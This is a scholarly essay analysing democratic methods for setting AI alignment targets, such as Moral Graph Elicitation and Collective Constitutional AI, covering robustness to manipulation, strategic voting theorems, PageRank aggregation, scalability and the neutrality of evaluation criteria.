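The participant who accepted a values card "only with fellow Christians" had begun her interview by writing that abortion is murder. Klingefjord and colleagues treat statements like this as a test of robustness, because they want an alignment target that slogans and political factions can't easily sway. Other people use "robust" for different demands, and a process that meets one may fail the others.

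### Four demands behind one word

OpenAI asked its grant applicants for ways to deal with trolls and fake accounts. Its announcement separately lists manipulation by special interest groups among the things that can undermine a democratic process. If a trade association persuades ten thousand of its members to join an open consultation, checking identities wouldn't help, because every account is genuine and nobody is trolling. Inviting a random sample would help, because the association couldn't sign up its members.

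Klingefjord and colleagues list several threats, including tyrants who persuade or threaten and plutocrats who pay for changes. Their study deals only with ideology among well-meaning people, such as someone who repeats a slogan about an issue they haven't thought about much.

For Gabriel, a robust process leads to principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice. This has little to do with resisting attacks, since people could live happily for decades with a principle that won support through a well-funded campaign, or regret one within a month of choosing it in an honest vote. Lasting endorsement is also hard to interpret. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others. They might keep endorsing a principle because they have stopped expecting anything better.

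Social choice theory adds the requirement that a process be *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their views. Even real, thoughtful people who are not swayed by slogans can have a reason to vote dishonestly.

| Demand | Who makes it | What failure would look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep out trolls and fake accounts | OpenAI | One person votes through fifty accounts |
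| Resist slogans and factional rhetoric | Klingefjord and colleagues | A campaign film changes which values people submit |
| Produce principles that last | Gabriel | People reject the principles after a year of living under them |
| Give no reward for misreporting | Social choice theorists | Someone votes against a rule she likes to help one she likes more |

### When it pays to vote dishonestly

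The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost no voting rule is strategyproof. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an exact statement of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose that there are at least three alternatives, that voters may rank them in any order, and that a rule $f$ uses the rankings, without any element of chance, to pick exactly one winner. Then $f$ has at least one of these properties:

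- *Dictatorial*: there is one fixed voter whose favorite always wins.
- *Imposing*: at least one alternative can't win, however people vote.
- *Manipulable*: in at least one situation, some voter gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

In symbols, a rule is manipulable if there are a voter $i$ with true ranking $\succ_i$, a false ranking $\succ_i'$, and rankings $\succ_{-i}$ for everybody else such that

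$$f(\succ_i', \succ_{-i}) \;\succ_i\; f(\succ_i, \succ_{-i})$$

"Manipulable" is a technical term here, and Conitzer and Walsh note that strategic voting need not be manipulative in the ordinary sense.

One of their examples applies easily to chatbots. Three people choose between refusing medical questions, answering them with a warning, and answering them freely. Whichever rule has the most votes wins, and in a tie the strictest tied rule wins. Ann votes to refuse and Ben votes for the warning. Cara likes free answers best and refusals least. If she votes for free answers, there is a three-way tie and the chatbot refuses. If she votes for the warning, the warning wins, which she prefers to a refusal.

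Organizers can get around the theorem, but only by giving something up. With only two alternatives, a simple majority vote is strategyproof. A voting rule can also be strategyproof if people's preferences follow a suitable pattern. The three medical rules run from strict to permissive, and perhaps everyone who prefers an extreme likes the middle option second best. The organizers could then line up the voters by their favorites and adopt the favorite of the person in the middle, which here is Ben's warning. Cara can't improve on this result by lying, because a false vote either changes nothing or makes the result stricter. But the answers to many questions about AI can't be ordered along one line. How a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion involves faith, safety and her freedom to decide, and people can combine these in many ways.

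Adding chance to a voting rule is of limited help against manipulation. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which only one person can affect the outcome and rules in which only two fixed alternatives can win. For example, drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice is strategyproof, but a company that consulted a thousand people this way would ignore 999 of their ballots.

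The theorem directly covers fewer of the input processes in this field than one might expect:

| Input process | Does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| A ranked vote to choose one of three or more policies | Yes, if no element of chance is involved |
| A yes-or-no vote on one policy | No, because there are only two outcomes |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey, with rankings of four answers | No, because company reviewers choose the result, not a fixed voting rule |
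| Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI) | Not directly, because people vote on separate statements and many statements win |
| Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) | Not directly, because people describe values and judge stories, and the result is a graph |

A process that the theorem doesn't cover can still be open to strategic behavior. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived his result from a more general theorem that doesn't require people to submit rankings. It applies to any process without chance that has at least three possible results and no dictator. In such a process, somebody's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do. CCAI and MGE have enough possible results, since every possible constitution or moral graph can count as a separate one. But they involve some chance, because people see only some of the statements and a language model's wording can vary,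 so even this theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Still, it is easy to construct cases where someone gains by misreporting.

Suppose Polis finds two groups of 100 people, and two statements compete for the last place in a constitution. Statement M is supported by 90 percent of the first group and 83 percent of the second, so its group-aware consensus score is about 0.747. Statement N is supported by 87 and 86 percent, so its score is about 0.748. A member of the first group who agrees with both statements but prefers M can vote against N. As long as her vote doesn't change the groups, N's score falls to about 0.740, and M takes the last place instead.

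In MGE, someone whose favorite value competes with curiosity could deny that a story about moving from discipline to curiosity shows a gain in wisdom, even if she thinks it does. If her vote is decisive, the graph loses the edge from discipline to curiosity, and curiosity may fall behind her favorite.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the theorem proves only that opportunities to gain by lying exist, not that they are common. Cara had to know how the other two would vote, and a voter among a thousand strangers usually doesn't know how the rest will vote. Conitzer and Walsh also discuss rules under which finding a useful false ballot is computationally hard, but a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most real elections.

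Lost information is probably the most relevant of the harms they attribute to strategic voting. If Cara votes for the warning, nobody learns that she wanted free answers, and learning what people want is the main reason to ask them. Strategic voting also gives well-informed people more influence than others.

Most consultations so far have given people little reason to manipulate them, since the results were not binding. If a company promised to follow a vote, people would have much stronger reasons to misreport their views, recruit allies or pay for votes. Good behavior in an advisory trial is therefore only weak evidence of how the same process would work if its results were binding.

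### What the ideology rating measured

Klingefjord and colleagues expect values cards to resist rhetoric because people learn what a value involves by living by it. A rousing speech can get someone to repeat "Defund the Police" more easily than it can give them memories of choices they never made. They claim only that such values are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate".

To test this, the researchers had a language model rate how ideologically motivated each participant's first message was, from 1 to 5. The prompt listed three signs of ideology, which were echoing political slogans while ignoring the specifics of the question, passing strong judgment on other people's lives, and trying to persuade the reader. The researchers grouped the messages as not, slightly or very ideological, then compared the ratings with the average answers to a later survey question: "Did the values you submitted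 and voted for express what you care about?"

The researchers thought that very ideological participants might find the process dishonest and suspect that it was meant to convert them. But participants overwhelmingly agreed that their values expressed what they cared about, and the researchers found no correlation between this agreement and the ideology rating.

This is a useful result, because a process that annoyed everyone with strong opinions would soon lose them. But it measures satisfaction rather than robustness. A robust target should be hard for a third party to influence, and no third party tried to influence this one. Successful propaganda could produce the same survey result, since people who have absorbed a campaign's message also feel that it expresses what they care about. And when nearly everybody agrees with a survey question, there is little variation in the answers for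 anything to correlate with.

The rating is also questionable. The paper defines an ideological statement as one that aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, but the prompt doesn't mention either, so the rating may instead pick out people who answer bluntly. The girl in the scenario asks what she should do, so "don't do it" is a direct reply, but also a strong judgment about someone else's life. "Help her find her own answer" would probably get a lower rating, although it relies on a view about moral authority that some religious people reject. The paper reports no comparison with human ratings that might show whether the model treats such answers evenly.

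Researchers could test resistance to rhetoric by showing half the participants a campaign film before their interviews and checking whether their cards differ from everyone else's. To test resistance to malicious actors, they could secretly pay a few participants to promote a value those participants don't hold, then check whether that value rises in the graph.

The size of the study suggests that such an attack might work. Five hundred participants each judged three stories, which gives at most 1,500 judgments. The finished graph has 100 edges, so the average edge is based on at most 15 judgments. If ten honest readers split six to four against an edge, three allies who say yes would create it.

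The allies could also influence which stories they saw, because the software selected stories close in meaning to a participant's own card. To change the part of the graph about religion, they would mainly have to submit religious cards. The interview probably wouldn't stop them, since 97 percent of participants produced a card and nobody checked their personal stories. The study's best defense may have been its invited sample, which made it hard for a group of allies to get in.

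### The interview about abortion

The published interview is with the participant whose answer to the abortion question scored as the most ideological under the rating prompt. The chatbot had asked how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the Christian girl's. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that the baby feels pain and has a soul.

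The chatbot asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values. She argued instead that God forbade killing, that people in ancient times knew how to end pregnancies, and that God never made an exception for babies. The chatbot asked again for a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her.

This time she said that she had once thought she was pregnant. She was in college and already a Christian, but she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about" herself. She remembered being scared and worried, and thought she hadn't fully considered the consequences. Since then she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. She now tried to think about how others would feel and looked to the Bible for guidance.

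The chatbot produced the "Religious Adherence" card from this. It lists situations where a user's religious beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not following them. It doesn't mention the sacredness of life, the baby's pain or the feelings of others. The participant hadn't spoken of loyalty or blessing.

She first responded "Yes exactly" to the card, as long as the user is a Christian. The chatbot assured her that the card was personal and asked whether she was now satisfied. She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot then asked only whether the card suited her own conversations with ChatGPT. She said yes, but repeated her condition about fellow Christians, and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

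During the interview, the chatbot shifted from asking how ChatGPT should answer a certain kind of question from anybody to asking how it should treat this one participant. Her first objection was relevant because her card went into a shared graph.

### A value beneath a slogan, or a missing conviction

On the researchers' reading, the interview worked. They distinguish a person's ideology from the values that led to it. Someone who campaigns against hierarchy at work might value listening to people with little power, value efficiency, or simply enjoy sharing a cause. A chatbot can learn little about how to talk to a frightened girl from this participant's statement about murder, and more from her experience of being frightened herself and later finding guidance in scripture. She also recognized the card as hers, and her condition holds in the scenario because the girl who asks for advice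 is a Christian.

There is also reason to be wary of counting what she first said. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others should behave, and that a system that counts these automatically could restrict others' freedom. On this view, an interview that moves people from judging others to describing their own choices protects everyone else.

But the participant first made a claim about abortion, and she meant it to apply to everyone. The card instead records that she relies on her faith, so someone who thinks she is completely wrong about abortion could endorse the card. It could even support the opposite advice, since a girl whose church permits abortion would get help following that church's teaching.

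Suppose an American in 1850 had told an interviewer that slavery was theft and must end everywhere. His statement would show all three of the prompt's signs of ideology. A card about following one's conscience might describe him accurately, but it would leave out his claim about slavery. Gabriel worries about moral errors that most of a society shares, and the people who notice such errors often pass strong judgment on how others live.

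The transcript supports the second reading on the main point, because the participant never gave up her conviction. She refused the card once, then accepted it with the same condition as before. The first reading is right that the interview found something else she cares about, but the card doesn't replace what she believes about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues call the resulting value "a substantial reduction in ideology", though the participant was apparently no less convinced. A satisfaction survey can't show which reading is correct, because she could truthfully say that the card expressed something she cares about.

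The votes on wisdom moved the graph further from her view. Her card ended up in a branch about religion where the winner was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which tells ChatGPT to consider a user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the winning values as less ideological and say that this one was widely endorsed. But a card that stresses conscience leans toward one side of a long dispute among Christians about whether conscience or religious authority should take precedence.

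It may still be right to keep her conviction out of a chatbot that people of every religion use. A company could defend a rule against telling Muslims that their faith is false, and most people would probably agree with the rule. The company should then announce it as a limit on what the public can decide, but the interview presented the omission as a description of her own values.

In a search for an overlapping consensus, the first of Gabriel's three routes, the chatbot could instead have told the participant that the same assistant would also talk to Muslims and Buddhists, and asked what rule she could accept for all of them. She might have agreed that the assistant should respect every faith, because it would then respect hers. If she had refused, the organizers would have learned that they had a real disagreement to deal with.

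Conitzer and Walsh describe a similar problem in voting. When organizers reject ballots that don't fit the desired pattern, they force voters to submit something other than what they think, without changing their preferences. MGE accepts values that guide a person's own choices, so someone whose main concern is a truth about everybody has to submit something else.

### How the model can influence participants

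The chatbot in this interview often summarized the participant's answers before asking its next question. When she said she had matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice, it answered that she seemed to value maturation, reflection and "changes in perspective". It did not mention which way she had changed. Later it asked whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes and repeated both phrases.

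She may have agreed with every word. But when a participant repeats an answer the interviewer suggested, we can't tell from the transcript whether she would have said it unprompted. Human interviewers can suggest answers too, but here one prompt shapes all 500 interviews, so any bias in it affects the whole graph. A hundred human interviewers would probably have different biases, and some of their errors would cancel out.

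Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the stories give the model more room to influence people. In the published example, no step in writing the story covers what the person lost by changing, so readers see only the case for the change.

Even a small effect could decide an edge. Suppose 46 percent of readers would call a change wiser after a balanced description, and a one-sided story persuades one in ten of the others. Support rises to about 51 percent, and the software draws the edge. Adding participants wouldn't correct this, because they would all read the same story.

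Researchers could measure the effect by writing two equally persuasive stories for each pair of values, one in each direction, and showing each reader one of them at random. If most readers say yes whichever story they see, they are responding to the writing. If most say yes in only one direction, the edge is much more credible. It would also help to repeat the interviews with another company's model, because in the original study OpenAI's model interviewed people about how OpenAI's chatbot should behave. There is no sign that OpenAI steered the results, but a company that wanted to could do so more cheaply through the interviewer than by bribing participants.

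Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that stories from participants' own conversations might eventually replace the ones GPT-4 generated, which they think would make the process more legitimate and robust. The participant in the published interview had already told such a story. As she saw it, she had moved from thinking mainly about herself to thinking about others, and from being pro-choice to opposing abortion. Many opponents of abortion would call this a gain in wisdom, but many supporters of abortion rights would disagree. A graph built from stories like hers might show more disagreement than one built from GPT-4's.

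## Scale: more participants, better values, or lower cost

Replacing GPT-4's stories with participants' own would probably take many more people than the 500 in the first trial. Klingefjord and colleagues think adding people would also produce wiser values, which is what they mean by calling an alignment target *scalable*. OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project use the word mostly for cost and reach, so a process can be scalable by one proposer's definition but not by another's.

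### What the proposers want to scale

For its grant program, OpenAI preferred processes that could run online, and accepted that this might sacrifice some benefits of meeting in person. A grant of $100,000 for at least 500 participants is at most $200 per person, which also had to cover staff and software, so a weekend assembly was hardly possible. The loss could be serious, because OpenAI describes good deliberation as people understanding each other's arguments and reconsidering their own views, which is probably harder for strangers who see each other's statements on a screen for a few seconds.

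OpenAI's factor doesn't require results to improve as more people join. If a million people used Polis without trouble, the process would have scaled, even if their favorite statement was still "The AI should always do the right thing".

Klingefjord and colleagues want more than this. They write that if a target gathered from $n$ people has good values, one gathered from $n + \epsilon$ should have even better ones, where "better" means relevant to more contexts, more precise and wiser. Their reason is that the public may accept a target only if very many people helped to make it, but AI companies won't train on it if mass participation makes it worse. Taken literally, the requirement is too strong, because one extra participant can always misread a story. It is more sensible to ask that the target improve on average as more people take part.

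A process can meet this requirement and still take a lot of time and computation. For each participant, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) took about 15 minutes and about 35,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. A million participants would need 250,000 hours and 35 billion tokens. Polis, by contrast, collects votes without a language model.

The Collective Intelligence Project cares most about reaching more places, communities and languages, so that the people who make decisions about AI overlap more with the people those decisions affect. It uses "scalable" almost as a criticism when it contrasts a lengthy citizens' assembly with a "low-fidelity but highly scalable national vote". It thinks people tend to participate in less detail when decisions are more complex, and hopes AI can help by translating and by supporting discussions. Its roadmap mentions Moral Machine,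 an online game about the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars, which collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Few consultations have had such a wide reach, but a player's choice between two crashes reveals little about their reasons.

The Collective Intelligence Project also makes a claim similar to the Institute's, that collective intelligence improves with more and better information from broader and more diverse sources. On this view, variety matters at least as much as numbers, and another thousand Americans might not add much variety.

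*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, uses "scalability" in another sense, to mean whether a moral graph would still work if an AI system far more intelligent than people added values and edges to it. For this, the Institute says, the AI must not be able to invent good-sounding reasoning for arbitrary changes, people must still be able to check the reasoning, and a long series of sound changes must not end in a biased or bizarre graph. A process could scale in this way without more human participants.

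### Whether votes get better with numbers

Klingefjord and colleagues claim that voting lacks the $n + \epsilon$ property. They argue that as more people vote, the vote captures less detail about what they want, so the largest votes tend to offer the fewest options. They also think that voting tends toward average opinion and can't use expert knowledge.

The point about detail is true of referendums but not of all voting. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants submitted their own statements, and more participants would have submitted more of them. The point about expert knowledge concerns accuracy, but by Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, as long as voters are independent and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right.

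Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, also describe a version for more than two options, in which each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With four options, if each voter has a 28 percent chance of choosing the correct one and a 24 percent chance of choosing each of the others, accuracy improves with the number of voters, and a very large vote is almost certainly right.

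The conditions are demanding, though. Three people who are each right 90 percent of the time reach a correct majority decision about 97 percent of the time. Adding two people who are each right 60 percent of the time lowers this to about 94 percent, even though the newcomers are right more often than wrong. Members can also become less competent as a group grows, because discussion becomes harder and people feel less responsible for the result.

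A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their votes still aren't independent if they have read the same misleading article. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both the competence and the independence condition. Roughly, voters are independent only once we hold fixed everything that influences them all, such as the evidence they share. But when that evidence is misleading, they are no longer likely to be right. In a more realistic theorem that allows for this, larger groups are still more likely to be right, but if the shared evidence is misleading in 20 percent of cases, their chance of being right never exceeds 80 percent. A similar limit applies to MGE, where everyone who votes on an edge has read the same GPT-4 story.

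The jury theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that this could be a standard society has already constructed, rather than an eternal moral truth. But Klingefjord and colleagues define wisdom by what a person *considers* wiser and avoid any ultimate standard. If "wiser" means whatever most participants judge to be wiser, adding people gives a better estimate of what the population thinks, but there is no further fact for the graph to match. To claim that values improve with $n$, the Institute needs some way to judge them other than the votes that produced the graph.

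### How PageRank combines judgments

Klingefjord and colleagues expect much of the improvement to come from combining judgments from different people. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than value B in some context, and another judges D wiser than A in the same context, giving two arrows, B → A → D. A and D tie with one vote each, but a vote count leaves out the fact that D beat a value that had itself won a comparison.

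PageRank takes it into account. Imagine someone wandering through the graph. At each step, she follows a random outgoing arrow with probability 0.85 (the usual "damping factor") and otherwise jumps to any of the three values at random. No arrow leaves D, so from there she always jumps at random. The PageRank of a value is the share of her time that she spends on it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_B &= 0.05 + 0.85\,\frac{R_D}{3} \\
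R_A &= R_B + 0.85\,R_B \\
R_D &= R_B + 0.85\,R_A
\end{aligned}
$$

She reaches B only by random jumps. She reaches A and D by the same jumps and also along an arrow. Since the three shares add up to 1, we get:

| Value | Votes received | PageRank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0 | 0.18 |
| A | 1 | 0.34 |
| D | 1 | 0.47 |

Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring for an unusual job. An employer could ask each person for the best candidate they know and follow the chain of referrals, instead of having everyone vote on the candidates. This works if people can recognize someone a little better at the job than they are, even if they could not name the best person.

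The comparison between B and A counts in D's favor only if wisdom judgments are *transitive*, meaning that if A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than B. This is plausible for one person. If she no longer needs B once she has A, and no longer needs A once she has D, she probably doesn't need B once she has D. But in the example, two different people made the judgments, and the first may never have seen D.

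Suppose the values are discipline, curiosity and letting a child choose his own projects. A parent might agree that curiosity covers what mattered about discipline, but not that letting the child choose does. If 80 percent of people accept each arrow, as few as 60 percent may accept both. If only 51 percent accept each, as few as 2 percent may accept both, and the winning value could then rest on reasoning that almost nobody fully accepts.

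Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that it seems to hold for at least one "step" but needs more research. Their evidence is the survey question that asked participants whether their value had ended up in a fair position, and it showed them only the value's immediate neighbors. Testing transitivity would require asking people who started with B to compare it directly with D.

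PageRank doesn't always respect transitivity either. If seven values point to A instead of one, and A still points to D, PageRank ranks A slightly above D, even though the only judgment comparing them favors D. With six, D stays ahead. The ranking mixes how wise people judge a value to be with how many other values it has beaten. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper on aligning AI together with institutions, still presents graph algorithms as a way to identify a group's wisest values, in contrast to voting, but in the example with seven values the algorithm ranks the more popular value higher.

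### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether their process brings out expertise in one of their three scenarios, the Christian girl considering an abortion, using relevant life experience as a stand-in for expertise. A language model searched the interviews for participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one, and found 60 conversations that covered 20 values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of these conversations, or about 13. As the researchers counted edges from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly.

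The result is encouraging, but the abstract's claim that expert values "often" rise to the top rests on one value in one scenario. The other 19 values came from people with the same kind of experience, and some of those values must have ranked lower. "Religious Adherence" may be one of them, since the participant behind it had once considered an abortion.

"Informed Autonomy" might also have risen for reasons unrelated to expertise. If GPT-4 writes more persuasive stories about autonomy than about obedience to scripture, each additional batch of votes would push it up, whoever first expressed it.

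In a stronger test, researchers would cover several subjects and decide who counts as an expert on each before collecting data. They would track all the experts' values and compare them with equally common values from other participants. Because a rise can result from the order in which people happened to take part, the researchers should also shuffle that order many times and rebuild the graph from 100, 200 and 400 people. People who took no part could then compare chatbot answers based on the small and large graphs, without knowing which was which. Their judgments would provide a standard other than the participants' own votes.

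Such a test would also show whether participants cast enough votes as the number of values grows. The 85 values in the first graph could form 3,570 pairs, but the graph has only 100 edges. In its first report, the Meaning Alignment Institute counted 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider. Each participant judges three stories, so twice as many people would supply twice as many judgments. But if they also doubled the number of values, the number of possible pairs would roughly quadruple. Merging similar cards and writing stories only for plausible pairs should help, though it isn't clear by how much.

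The Institute planned a larger trial with 100 cases and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a separate project that raised $5,550 to fine-tune an open-source model.

### Whether this is rule by experts

Other methods draw on expertise by choosing experts in advance, giving more weight to people with credentials, or having experts brief the participants. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this prevents organizers from discovering expertise they didn't expect. But one could answer that MGE is also a form of rule by experts. If the aim is for the values of people with special experience to win even when most people hold other values, then most people lose influence, and it is harder to see who gains it.

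This seems mostly wrong as a description of how people take part. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, the philosopher David Estlund rejects rule by the competent because nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded have a fair complaint. MGE excludes nobody for lack of competence. Women who had considered an abortion couldn't put "Informed Autonomy" first by themselves, because the people who read the story have to agree to an edge. The women's influence depended on that agreement, much as a doctor without a legal right to decide depends on patients choosing to follow the advice.

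The objection applies more strongly to PageRank. Someone who agrees that curiosity is wiser than discipline may not realize that her vote also helps a third value she has never seen. People can consent to learning from others and still want to know how their votes are counted.

Researchers have to choose experts when they test the process, even if nobody chooses them when it is run. Klingefjord and colleagues chose women who had considered an abortion, which assumes that facing the decision is the relevant experience. That is reasonable if the question is how to talk to a frightened girl, but someone who thinks the main question is what people owe the unborn might have chosen theologians. OpenAI's 2023 announcement is more open about such choices. It suggests that questions about children and technology might need educators and psychologists, and that questions about a minority might need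 more participants from that minority. Organizers who follow this advice have to name their experts, so other people can dispute the choice.

### Missing people and changing opinions

A larger sample doesn't help if everyone in it comes from the same part of the population. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, most of its grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide, because most recruitment platforms didn't reach them. Suppose half of a country is online, and 60 percent of that half supports a rule, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. True support is 50 percent. An online survey of 1,000 people would show about 60 percent support, give or take 3 points, and a survey of a million would show almost exactly 60 percent. The larger survey would still be off by 10 points, but its smaller margin of error would make it look more certain. Some teams found that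 online recruits were more optimistic about AI, so this kind of error is a real concern.

Reaching people in person still leaves problems, such as the trouble Rappler had with transcription in the Philippines. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, gave people a reason to join by building a platform that pays African creatives for contributing to machine learning about their own designs and backgrounds.

The Collective Intelligence Project lists further barriers, including a lack of local experience with such processes and a lack of interest from powerful organizations. It recommends using translators from the local community, sharing guides among organizers, and running one process in several regions at once so that regions that already get attention can help bring in the others. Each new language adds work, so expanding reach in the project's sense tends to raise costs.

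Adding participants from more countries could also make a moral graph less complete. Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how well MGE would work in places such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates. People there might contribute values for contexts that Americans rarely face, but they might also disagree with Americans about which of two values is wiser. The software leaves out edges that people dispute, so including these participants could remove guidance that the graph would otherwise give.

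The grant teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, so it is unclear how long any result stays valid. Some of this change may be due to chance. Two random samples of 500 people can easily differ by 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question without anyone changing their mind, and larger samples would reduce this difference. If people really do change their minds, organizers have to ask again, and a cheap monthly survey may be more useful than one expensive consultation. Participants in the Collective Dialogues project seemed to want repeated consultation, since a clause calling for regular updates to the policy had 85 percent support on average.

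The Institute hopes that the values beneath people's opinions last longer than the opinions themselves. One could check this by interviewing the same people a month later to see whether they still recognize their cards. If their values have changed too, a graph that keeps adding participants will combine new judgments with old ones that people no longer hold, and the organizers will have to decide when a vote is too old to count.

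## What neutrality could mean for a list of criteria

"Scalable" can mean either cheap to run or wiser with more people, and whoever defines it influences whether Polis or Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) looks better. A definition can help one method without being unfair to the rest, though it seems unfair when the people who chose the definition also built one of the methods. Whether a list of criteria is neutral therefore depends on what "neutral" means.

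### Four senses of neutrality

Political philosophers disagree about whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Richard Arneson distinguishes neutrality of aim, effect and justification. For example, a law that requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them is neutral in aim if lawmakers didn't pass it to make life harder for religious minorities. It isn't neutral in effect, because some Jews and Muslims can no longer get meat that meets their religious rules. It is neutral in justification if the reason for it, reducing animals' pain, doesn't depend on one religion being better than another.

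By analogy, a criteria list is neutral in intention if its writers weren't trying to help a particular method, and neutral in effect if no method does better because of it. It is neutral in justification if the case for each criterion doesn't rest on a view that people who prefer other methods could reasonably reject.

Voting theory has a narrower sense, from a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. Each of $n$ voters chooses between two options by casting $+1$, $-1$ or $0$ (no preference), and a rule $f$ turns the votes into a win for one option or a tie. May considered four conditions:

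- *Decisiveness*: the rule gives a result for every combination of votes.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so $f(-d_1,\dots,-d_n) = -f(d_1,\dots,d_n)$.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves toward it, it wins.

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four of these harmless-sounding conditions. Bridging fails the third, neutrality. In the invented Polis conversation from the background section, statement X had 78.5 percent support but a consensus score of only 0.38, so a cut-off like the one in Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI) would exclude it. If everyone switched sides, X would have 21.5 percent support and would still be excluded. The cut-off makes it harder to include a statement than to exclude one, and people who want to protect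 minorities may prefer it for that reason.

A criteria list treats methods alike in May's sense if swapping the names of two methods swaps their scores. Almost any list passes this test, because it only has to avoid naming a method. An employer can favor his nephew without naming him by advertising for someone who speaks Finnish and plays the oboe, as the nephew does. A requirement that values be represented separately, each with its context, favors moral graphs in the same way.

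Neutrality of intention is possible but hard to check, and an author with good intentions can still write a slanted definition. Neutrality of effect isn't worth having, since a criterion that gives every method the same score is useless for comparing them. Neutrality of justification is therefore the kind worth arguing about.

### The argument that no usable list is neutral

The case against neutrality runs as follows:

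1. A criterion needs a definition or a test before anyone can use it to compare methods.
2. The definition draws on a view of what values are, or of what makes a decision rightful.
3. Methods of gathering public input embody such views too.
4. So any usable criterion favors the methods that share its view.

The first premise is true of close comparisons. Without a definition, the word "legitimate" is too vague to decide between CCAI and MGE, though nobody needs a definition to reject a consultation whose organizers threw away half the votes.

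The second premise is true of some criteria. Klingefjord and colleagues quote a definition from Gabriel on which values are facts about what is good or bad, but object that it is hard to put into practice. They instead define values as criteria that people choose by. Suppose a criterion requires a target to contain people's values. On Gabriel's definition, the target could contain the claim that abortion is wrong if that claim is true, but on Klingefjord and colleagues' definition it could not, whether or not the claim is true.

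Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that their kind of value makes it easier to judge a model's answers. For the question about abortion, they contrast rules such as "Follow the word of the religious leader" with criteria such as whether the assistant can help the person find someone with more life experience. But it is fairly easy to check whether an answer follows the rule about the religious leader. Someone who thinks morality consists mainly of rules could accept the criterion "clear enough to judge behavior by" and think that rules meet it best.

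Other definitions depend much less on philosophy. The cost per participant, the accuracy of a transcript, and whether an outsider can recompute the result from published votes all mean about the same thing to everyone, though people may disagree about how much they matter.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tried to write criteria that need no moral standard. Their criteria apply to AI agents, not consultations, but are a good test of the second premise. An agent's decisions should stay the same when someone rewords the situation, shift in only one direction as the stakes rise, and not resemble a coin flip. The agent should also never choose an option if every stakeholder prefers another option that every authority permits. Libert and colleagues describe this last condition, *Pareto viability*, as their only normative commitment. They tested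 nine models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant for leaks. No model behaved coherently in all three, and rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points.

A swing of 99 points because of wording looks bad on almost any moral view. The condition about coin flips is more controversial than Libert and colleagues suggest, because tossing a coin is a traditional way to be fair to two sides with equal claims. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a voting method called *maximal lotteries* that randomizes on purpose. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, it spreads the probability over all three. An agent that followed this method could score poorly on decisiveness while doing what its designers thought was fair.

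The third premise is true of a complete procedure, including its counting rule, but less true of the tools. Standard training on human feedback treats raters who disagree as noisy observers of one truth. CCAI gives weight to agreement across groups, and MGE assumes that people can learn to choose by better values. These are views about what makes a result right, but people can use a method without holding its view. A city might choose Polis because the software is free, and could then rank the votes by plain majority.

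The conclusion follows if "favors" only means that some methods score higher. But one could reply that favoring a method for good reasons isn't bias. For example, a ban on buying votes disadvantages any method that allows it, but few people would call the ban unfair.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives a less obvious example. It describes a system in which a language model proposes several answers and a "jury" of small reward models, each fitted to one person's preferences, votes on them. Language models tend to produce clusters of similar answers, which can split the votes of jurors who agree, so Freedman wants a voting rule that near-duplicates don't affect. This criterion favors instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, over several other voting rules. But supporters of those rules can also see the problem with vote-splitting,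 and could accept it as a reason for the criterion.

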